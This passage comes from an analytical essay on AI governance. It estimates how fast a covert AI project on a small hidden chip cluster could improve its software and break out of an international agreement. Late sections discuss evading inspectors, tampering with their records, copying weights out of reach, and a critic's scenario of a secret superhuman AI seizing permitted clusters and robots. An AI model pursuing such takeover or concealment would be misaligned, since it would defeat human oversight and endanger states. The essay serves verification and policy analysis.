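Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace it. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ) · K, a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise while compute stays fixed.

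The table gives the speed of research relative to today's when labour grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights on the two inputs.

| ρ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The value of ρ makes fairly little difference with ten times the labour, but it matters a great deal at the scale full automation would allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. With a thousand times the labour, research would go 32 times as fast if ρ were 0 but less than five times as fast if it were −0.4.

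The figure of −0.4 corresponds to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Epoch AI used to argue that a software-only explosion would end early. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. These imply ceilings from about twice today's speed to about 100 times. Once output reaches the ceiling, research input stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so under the growth law each further doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last.

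A ceiling that rules out an explosion may still be too high for an agreement. In the worked example in the first section, a 50 percent average speedup of the second stage was enough to eliminate the margin, and even the lowest ceiling in the table is higher than that. But the ceiling is proportional to K, so it would be lower for a hidden project with few chips.

Limited compute can also make the loop fade without putting a ceiling on progress. If ρ is 0, more labour always helps, but doubling labour alone achieves less than doubling both inputs, so r must be multiplied by labour's share of the weight. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about one third, which lowers their central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, all below the threshold. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, from the previous section, gives labour a weight of 0.55, which would put the same estimates between about 0.7 and 1.05.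 The same historical data can therefore support either a fading loop or one very close to the threshold, depending on labour's weight, which nobody has measured well.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Few people have tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs can easily substitute one for the other, they should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher, and the strength of that response gives σ.

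In the first specification, research depends on the raw amount of compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, far above 1, so AI labour could replace scarce compute and the loop would accelerate whenever r is above 1. In the second specification, research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments takes more compute as the models grow. Here the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be worthless without extra experiments.

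When σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, so growth can accelerate into an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

The data are too thin to settle which specification is right. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the second specification, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first specification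 uses better data, but its estimate changed when they added the size of training runs to the calculation, and it should not have.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to get better evidence. A lab could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare their output, or check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Such experiments may be impractical for outsiders, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run.

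### Can a lab make do with smaller experiments?

The most important reply to the compute objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to the formula double, so research output doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling rises with it. The loop again accelerates whenever r is above 1.

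Sceptics can answer that a lab needs tests on models close to its best ones, and that these models grow as fast as its software improves. Davidson doubts this for two reasons. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Second, for ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell considerably. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a strict requirement for near-frontier tests, but weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because the labs' total compute and staff were both growing during that time.

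Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs in some cases, and more research might improve their methods. But they could learn less and less from small experiments as frontier models grow.

Davidson also argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways to work when one input becomes abundant,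 and fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in weeks.

Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Part of his reasoning rests on the maximum research speed that each value of ρ implies. He finds a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible with unlimited superintelligent researchers, because they could do so much by designing better experiments, stopping poor ones early and optimising every other part of the process. He formed this judgement in conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. Still, his examples show that labs have more ways to save compute than a factory has to save machinery.

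An earlier report by Davidson and Daniel Eth assumed that ρ was 0, which Davidson now thinks was a little too high. In 2025 he put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 percent despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute, or about 17 doublings, within a year on the same hardware. A covert project might need far fewer doublings to break out, so a dangerous acceleration could be considerably more likely than an explosion in this sense.

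### Training time and data

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers and chips a project has. Leading training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every doubling in the earlier table required a new three-month run, the accelerating case could not speed up, and its six doublings would take 18 months instead of 11. Labs can avoid part of this delay by improving a model after its initial training or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much time these methods can save.

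Data could also limit progress. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Labs increasingly let models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed, which works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. AI research is also fairly well suited to this, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Progress in biology depends more on slow, expensive laboratory work, which is one reason skill at AI research may not carry over quickly to other fields.

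### What forecasters expect now

The rapid progress of AI in mathematics has persuaded some people that research automation is near. One of them is Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Patel now thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

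The essay's main argument is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours by persisting and connecting ideas from different areas, without being especially good at asking deep new questions. Those questions are much of the point of mathematics, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter. A researcher that relentlessly tries combinations of known ideas would therefore be very valuable to them. Patel cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already known at the time.

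Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is deciding what to measure and building the training data. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel and collaborators also compared training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did, but the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other subjects, so automated researchers might do it too. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

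Mathematics is a better guide to the thinking part of AI research than to the experimental part, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may take thousands of chips. The successes in mathematics therefore make it more likely that AI can supply the labour in the formula above, but they don't determine the value of ρ.

The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts earlier. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The change came largely from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can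 complete, based on the time a human expert would need. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the task length required of an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him.

By November, Kokotajlo expected something stronger to come sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave slightly better than even odds that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, more likely than not by a lot.

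Kokotajlo's opponent, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, named the software-only loop as their main disagreement. Erdil doubts that a fixed pool of compute and data can support a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude and yields something like ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is fairly early for a sceptic. In an earlier interview with Patel, he had expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades.

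Kokotajlo and Erdil both accept that AI can speed up AI research. They disagree about how long the acceleration lasts on fixed compute, and the measurements are worst on that question. Even Erdil's odds are high for governments that would rely on an agreement for their security. But both forecasts are about what the largest AI companies could do with their clusters, and a covert project would have to run the same feedback loop on far fewer chips.

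## How fast the loop could run on a small hidden cluster

A covert project would have one advantage over AI companies like OpenAI, which spend much of their compute on answering users. It would have no customers, so it could put every chip into research. It would need to, because the same few chips would have to do three jobs.

### Three jobs for the same chips

Some of the chips would run the AI researchers, since every copy of a model uses hardware while it reads, plans and writes code. Others would run experiments to test the researchers' ideas. The rest would train the next model, without which the project would have only the AI researchers it started with.

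Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for research speed gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experimental compute a weight of 0.45. If AI does all the work, the amount of labour depends on how many chips run the AI researchers, so the best split gives them 55 percent of the research chips and experiments 45 percent. A project that gave the AI researchers 90 percent would work a third more slowly, because they would keep waiting for results. One that gave them only 10 percent would work at little more than half the best speed, because it would have too few researchers to design the experiments it had chips for.

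Training a new model is the hardest job to fit on a small hidden cluster. Suppose a very large company would train its next model on five million chips for three months. The same run would take a hidden cluster of 500,000 chips two and a half years, using every chip and leaving none for research. If training used only a third of the chips, research could continue, but the run would take seven and a half years.

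Better software would ease all three shortages, but the project first has to discover the improvements with too few researchers and experiments.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed public estimate of what a hidden project could achieve comes from the AI Futures Project, which published an analysis of covert projects alongside Plan A. The analysis assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins, and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are carried out competently. Under these assumptions, the group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

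Its median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) In the scenario branch where China attempts a covert project, the AI Futures Project assumes a smaller cluster of about 500,000, when the world has about 200 million.

Smugglers have already moved chips on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Smuggling chips is presumably easier than hiding them from inspectors for years, and even the smuggling was partly exposed. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

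In the scenario in the AI Futures Project's plan, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents progresses far more slowly than an open race would. The open race would reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause takes effect. The hidden project doesn't match top human experts until 2043, and a reader in the online discussion of the plan worked out that it would reach superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why the project should need more than ten years to do one year of work. The reply was that compute is a key driver of progress, and the hidden project would have far less of it than a normal one.

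Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports the same conclusion on Astral Codex Ten. He supposes that China hides 1.5 percent of its compute and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that an intelligence explosion giving China a decisive advantage would then take "somewhere north of a decade". If he means 1.5 percent of China's own chips, that is much less compute than the top of the group's range, which is measured as a share of the world's chips.

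The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert project in this scenario would both stay hidden and move fast enough, and infers that China would not find the attempt worthwhile. One reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because an agreement that slowed America down would benefit China even if the hidden project failed.

### What a two-hundredth of the compute can do

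Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer to the group's own model of hidden projects. If half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents went to AI research, a hidden project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much research compute. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, the project runs at 1/√200, or about 7 percent, of full speed and takes 14 years to do one year of full-speed research. Counting from 2030, it finishes in 2044, the same year as in the scenario. If the pace instead rises in proportion to compute, the project runs at 0.5 percent of full speed and takes 200 years.

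The table repeats the calculation for the group's whole range.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Pace (square root) | Time for one year of full-speed research | Pace (proportional) | Time for one year of full-speed research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 22 years | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 7% | 14 years | 0.5% | 200 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 12% | 8 years | 1.5% | 67 years |
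| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 17% | 6 years | 2.8% | 36 years |

Even the largest of these clusters needs six years. In the first section's worked example, discovery and response together took 18 months.

Both rules are special cases of the growth law in the previous section. When AI does all the research, research input is proportional to compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A, so

growth rate of A = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

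The square-root rule corresponds to a λ of 0.5 and the proportional rule to a λ of 1. Under either rule, a smaller cluster makes every doubling of efficiency take longer by the same factor, but it doesn't change the returns to research, r. A loop that accelerates at a large lab would therefore also accelerate on a hidden cluster, but from a much slower start. In the previous section's accelerating example, where λ was 0.6, six doublings took 11 months. With 1/200 of the compute, each doubling takes 24 times as long, and the six take about 22 years.

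A higher λ makes the hidden project even slower. With Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40, a well-equipped lab reaches a tenfold acceleration in 17 months, but a lab with one two-hundredth of the compute would need more than 2,000 years. That figure extrapolates the growth law too far beyond its data to be trusted. Still, anyone who expects a very fast explosion at a big lab because extra researchers add so much should also expect a small lab to progress much more slowly because it has so few.

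### Small compared with what?

These percentages depend on what counts as full speed. The calculation pools all the world's research compute, but in a race that compute would be split among competing companies that duplicate much of each other's work. If the leading company had a fifth of the total, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have a fortieth of the leader's compute. By the square-root rule, it would work at 16 percent of the leader's pace and need a little over six years to do what the leader does in one.

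Full speed in 2029 would also be very fast by today's standards, even though the hidden cluster would be small compared with the others the scenario expects by then. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for its earlier scenario, AI 2027, put the world's stock at the time at 10 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 500,000 would have been a twentieth of that. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the hidden chips averaged 40 percent of that rate, the cluster would take less than an hour and a half to reach the 10^24-operation limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose, and less than six hours to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1.

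A reply in the same discussion, on behalf of the AI Futures Project, suggests that a hidden project could make progress with even fewer resources. In its scenario, the world has dismantled its chip industry, and a covert project with 100,000 chips improves its algorithms by a factor of ten to a hundred between 2030 and 2040. By 2040, the project is a few years from fully automating AI research. Its gains average 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, compared with about threefold recently for the whole field, so it would advance at roughly a fifth to two fifths of the field's recent pace. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a project could move far more slowly than an intelligence explosion and still fully automate AI research within a couple of decades.

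A covert project might run out of working chips before it finishes. A participant in the discussion said that AI chips probably mostly break after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that could not replace them. If half of the surviving chips fail every five years, the square-root rule implies that the pace of research halves every ten years. A project that would have taken 14 years with a constant supply of chips would then take more than 50. Chip failures matter much less for a project that can finish in three or four years.

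Alexander warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a model that now needs a city-sized data centre to train might eventually need only the sort of computer a university owns. Once that is true of a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding enough hardware to train one. This is one reason he thinks an agreement has at most a few decades to achieve its purpose.

### How much compute a discovery takes

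All these estimates assume that research progress depends heavily on compute, but many of the ideas behind today's models needed very little. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the number of operations in the original paper's experiments and the power of the hardware that ran them.

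Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, including all the variants that its inventors trained for comparison. They used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of its peak, would perform that many operations in a fifth of a second. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to know the result would be identical. The inventors sometimes needed many chips for a short test. ZeRO, a method for large-scale training, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

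Barnett then found that a cap of eight H100s per team would have ruled out only about half of these discoveries, as would a cap at the total compute used to train GPT-2. Barnett, who works at MIRI and favours strict limits on AI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware grew about twofold. If these trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. That would put most discoveries out of reach for a team with eight chips, but a cluster of 500,000 could work on 500 of them at once. If it gave a third of its chips to experiments, it could perform the operations for about 2,000 such discoveries in a year. Even if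 failed attempts meant that each success took a hundred times as much computation, the cluster could still produce about 20 a year, compared with 36 in Barnett's whole list.

That is hard to reconcile with a project that needs 14 years to do one year of work, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. The list counts only published experiments, not failed ones, and it counts the first demonstration of an idea but usually not the later, larger tests that showed it worked in big models. It also leaves out whatever the most advanced companies discovered and kept secret, as well as methods for improving a model after pretraining, though Barnett thinks those methods may have needed less compute.

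The trend after 2028 matters even more. If the operations per discovery keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will rise a hundredfold in five years, and the hidden cluster will go from 20 discoveries a year to one every five years. But researchers may be running larger experiments simply because they have more chips. Barnett finds that teams with more powerful hardware use more operations, and expects that under a shortage they would run smaller tests, stop bad ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small systems. We can't tell from the historical data how far researchers could reduce their compute use if they had to, because the data come from a period when compute was growing quickly.

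### Why some discoveries pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important algorithmic improvements of the past decade took little compute to discover but are of little use to anyone without a large cluster. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they trained small models, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance.

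Most of the improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the transformer, but combining all the changes gave only 7.9-fold. Even after adding other innovations from published estimates, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, out of the total of 22,000-fold.

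Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gain by comparing the transformer with the LSTM at different sizes. In their experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2017, the gain was about 77-fold. A second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, also helped more in larger runs. At the scale of 2023, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain they could reconstruct, in logarithmic terms.

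This means the usual figures for algorithmic progress overstate what a hidden project would gain on a small cluster. It also makes good ideas harder to recognise. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but most of its advantage showed only in runs far larger than its inventors could carry out. A covert project might find a similar idea and discard it because it looked like a modest improvement in the largest test the project could run.

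It is less clear how much this would slow a cluster of 500,000 H100s. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the results for 2023 are extrapolated from them. But if the hidden cluster used all its chips for three months, it could perform more than 10^27 operations, at least ten times as many as developers used for the leading models of 2025, going by Barnett's figures. It would therefore benefit fully from every method that worked in those models, and would miss only the methods that need still larger runs.

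One reader discussing the AI Futures Project's plan argued that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and that a small lab is therefore unlikely to discover a new kind of AI that reaches superintelligence without massive compute. Gundlach and colleagues' similar figure of 88 percent only weakly supports this prediction, because it measures how much two past changes helped in large training runs, which is little evidence of how often someone will find a method that works well in small ones.

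Another reader feared the discovery of a learning algorithm so efficient that it would produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Nobody can estimate how likely this is from the history of language models, since such an algorithm would be a break with that history. It would also defeat any agreement that relies on counting chips. A third participant noted that if both governments learned of the algorithm, each could run many superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge.

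### Methods that leak from permitted research

A hidden project could use discoveries made elsewhere, because ideas spread more easily than chips, through published papers or conversations. Under Plan A, it would have little need for spies, because the plan requires companies to publish their AI research.

If permitted research kept making training three times as efficient every year, and every improvement reached the hidden project and worked on its cluster, leaks would make up for a 200-fold shortage of compute in

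ln 200 / ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years.

The project could then match the world's combined research effort when the agreement began. If a decisive lead had been one year of full-speed research away at that point, breakout would take about six years instead of 14. AI could shorten this further by speeding up the permitted research.

The AI Futures Project says that limiting leaks is one of the main reasons Plan A lets AI improve mostly through more compute and holds back better algorithms. The plan also tries to steer companies towards progress that is hard to copy, such as large collections of practice tasks for models, software designed for particular hardware, and methods that work only at great scale. New architectures and better training methods spread more easily.

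A critic in the discussion doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way. The critic imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a dataset for making its model smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, but an overworked American agency takes months to look into it, and by then other companies have copied the technique. If regulation halves the rate, efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year, and leaks take 9.6 years to make up for the shortage.

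Dependence on scale would slow this down further. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, offsetting a 200-fold shortage would take almost 13 years. A cluster of 500,000 H100s would probably benefit more from leaks than this rate suggests, because it is far larger than the systems they tested.

The conclusion that a hidden project would need more than a decade therefore depends on how well the agreement controls research as well as chips. If others can freely develop and share better algorithms, the project can wait for their results and do only the last part of the work itself, the part that the agreement forbids.

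### A workforce that already exists

By the mid-2030s, Plan A allows AI at the level of top human experts in many countries, but the hidden project in the scenario seems to start from something weaker. The reader who asked about the ten years also asked why the project wouldn't take this widely used technology and "finish the last mile". Plan A tries to prevent this by locking the models in guarded data centres. If a government did obtain a model, it would start with an expert workforce and skip years of training.

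The growth law gives a rough estimate of how much this would help. Suppose a stolen model and leaked methods together make the project's software a hundred times as efficient. In the accelerating example, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.28, the pace rises by a factor of 100^0.32, or about 4.4, so six doublings on the hidden cluster take five years instead of 22. In the fading example, where β is 0.92, the better software makes each further doubling take 4.4 times as long, because the easier discoveries have already been made. The project still starts closer to its goal, but its workforce can't make much more progress.

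A shortage of experiments would soon limit even a large expert workforce. If one chip could run one expert AI, a third of the hidden cluster could run more than 160,000 AI researchers. They would have to share the remaining chips for their experiments and for training the next model. The project would probably do better with fewer researchers and more experiments.

The danger then depends largely on how much research remains when the agreement begins. At 7 percent of full speed, a hidden project does about five and a half weeks of full-speed research in 18 months, the time that inspectors and governments needed in the worked example. That is enough for the project to break out before they can stop it if a decisive lead is only a month of full-speed research away, but far too little if the lead is a year away.

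Such a short distance is possible in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when a large lab might make years' worth of ordinary progress in a few months. Plan A begins about a year before the Automated Coder arrives, with a deal set in 2029, and treats covert projects as much more worrying if the deal starts after the Automated Coder arrives. In the July interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Even on that forecast, a deal signed in 2029 would probably come too late for the reassuring version of the calculation to apply.

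## What each month of undetected work costs

When inspectors find a covert project a year late, the extra year of research may have advanced it a little or a lot, depending on whether its progress was slowing down or speeding up by then.

Suppose the project needs 12 months to double the efficiency of its software for the first time. In the accelerating loop described earlier, each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the fourth ends in about month 35 and the seventh in about month 47. Twelve months of undetected work therefore produces one doubling at the start but three between months 35 and 47. At a steady pace, it always produces one. If each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, a year of undetected work produces less the later it comes. The table shows how many doublings the project makes in each year that it stays hidden.

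| Months without discovery | Fading (each doubling takes 1.25× as long) | Steady | Accelerating (each doubling takes 0.8× as long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12–24 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 24–36 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 36–48 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Total | 3.1 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Total gain in efficiency | 9-fold | 16-fold | 150-fold |

On the accelerating curve, the project makes its software about 5 percent more efficient in its first month and 28 percent more efficient in its 48th.

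A first doubling in 12 months assumes a large hidden cluster. Under the growth law used in these examples, a lab that needs three months for its first doubling would need about 12 months with a tenth of its compute, and about six years with a two-hundredth. In the six-year case, every milestone in the table would take six times as long to reach, and a project that went undetected for its whole first year would gain about a sixth of a doubling.

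The project keeps working while governments decide what to do, so the same response time also allows more progress the later inspectors find the project. If governments need six months, the accelerating project gains about half a doubling in that time when inspectors find it in month 6, and 1.3 doublings when they find it in month 36.

The table also shows the lead the project would have over a rival that began the same programme 12 months later. On the accelerating curve, this lead widens even though both follow the same path. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy example of two economies whose growth keeps accelerating. The one that started ahead is about 20 times as large as the other at one point and about 150 times as large one period later.

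These comparisons assume equal resources, but the parties that kept the agreement would have far more chips. By the square-root rule, 200 times the compute would let them redo 14 years of hidden work in one year, but only if they abandoned the agreement.

### Which curve the evidence favours

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes three positions that roughly match the columns of the table: lasting bottlenecks, gradual progress and a rapid feedback loop. The evidence doesn't settle which is right. Estimates of the returns to research fall above or below the threshold for acceleration depending on how much weight they give to compute. In a 2025 forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that progress would accelerate once AI did the research. They projected that over a decade, better algorithms would double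 training efficiency each year without a feedback loop and increase it eightfold, or three doublings, each year with one. They also thought the loop would have plenty of room to continue, since by their very rough estimate language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, a gap of almost 17 doublings.

A project that started with today's models would probably begin near the steady or fading curve, because people still do essential parts of the work. It could move to the accelerating curve once its models took over those parts. Each month of delay in detecting the project would then be much more harmful, even if satellites could see no change at the site.

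Governments can worry most about delay in later years even if they don't know which curve is right. If the accelerating and fading curves are equally likely, a year's delay adds an average of one doubling in the first year and nearly 1.9 in the fourth. The fourth year adds more than the first, on average, as long as the accelerating curve has more than about a one-in-six chance of being right.

Outsiders watching a secret site would also struggle to tell from the project's results which curve it is following. After 24 months, the fading project has made 1.8 doublings and the accelerating one 2.3. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not measure the change in pace precisely, and outsiders could not expect to do better.

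### What a late discovery can undo

Governments that find a covert project can take away its chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance, points out that compute, unlike algorithms and data, is physical and can therefore be controlled directly. Inspectors can count, seize or destroy chips.

A trained model is much harder to take back. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file that the project's staff could copy to another site before inspectors arrived. Inspectors could delete every copy they found, but they couldn't show that none remained. The methods are harder still to remove, because researchers remember them. Daley warns that an agreement provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

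Each doubling of efficiency also halves the number of chips the project needs to start again. Suppose governments seize all 500,000 chips it began with. If the seizure comes in month 12, the project needs 250,000 new chips to regain its original research capacity. If it comes in month 48, the project needs about 58,000 on the fading curve, 31,000 on the steady one and 3,400 on the accelerating one. A state could hide 3,400 chips far more easily than 250,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods work well only at large scale, so the true numbers would probably be higher.

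A copied model also keeps most of its value as a researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes a fictional American company whose own AI makes its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026. Chinese spies could steal the model and speed up China's research by nearly 50 percent, whereas a year earlier the worst they could have done was steal the company's algorithmic secrets. Similarly, people who kept a copy of a covert project's model could take most of its speedup to a new site, if they had enough chips to run it.

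Governments could instead try to cancel the lead by making the violator share its model and methods with the other parties. But every party would then have a capability that the agreement forbids, and the next violator would start with more advanced AI.

### When a lead becomes an advantage

More efficient software becomes a threat once a government can use it against other states. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could subdue its rivals without neutralizing their nuclear weapons, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly could also defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missile fired in return. They forecast that even a tenfold speedup of AI research, which would fit a decade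 of progress into a year, might let one state outpace the others, and that its advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". During such an explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

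Cyber operations are the most plausible quick use of a hidden lead, because they need no factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computer science, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A project that became very good at finding software flaws could steal methods from permitted labs, tamper with the records that inspectors rely on, or break into other people's computing clusters. Better concealment would give it more time, and more compute would let it work faster, so a modest lead could grow.

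How much a secretly built AI could take over depends on the agreement. One critic of Plan A fears that such an AI, if smarter than any other, could work out how to move a few percent of the world's huge permitted clusters out of reach of bombs, then run on those chips and use the robots and drones that the plan allows. A reply on behalf of the AI Futures Project suggests that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Presumably this is because rivals under Plan A would have powerful AI of their own. Both arguments could be right, since Plan A makes a lead of a given size harder to get but leaves more for the leader to seize.

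In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. A state might need AI 15 steps ahead of its rivals', and a lead that large may be hard to get. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that states would quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and robots can't yet build these fast enough.

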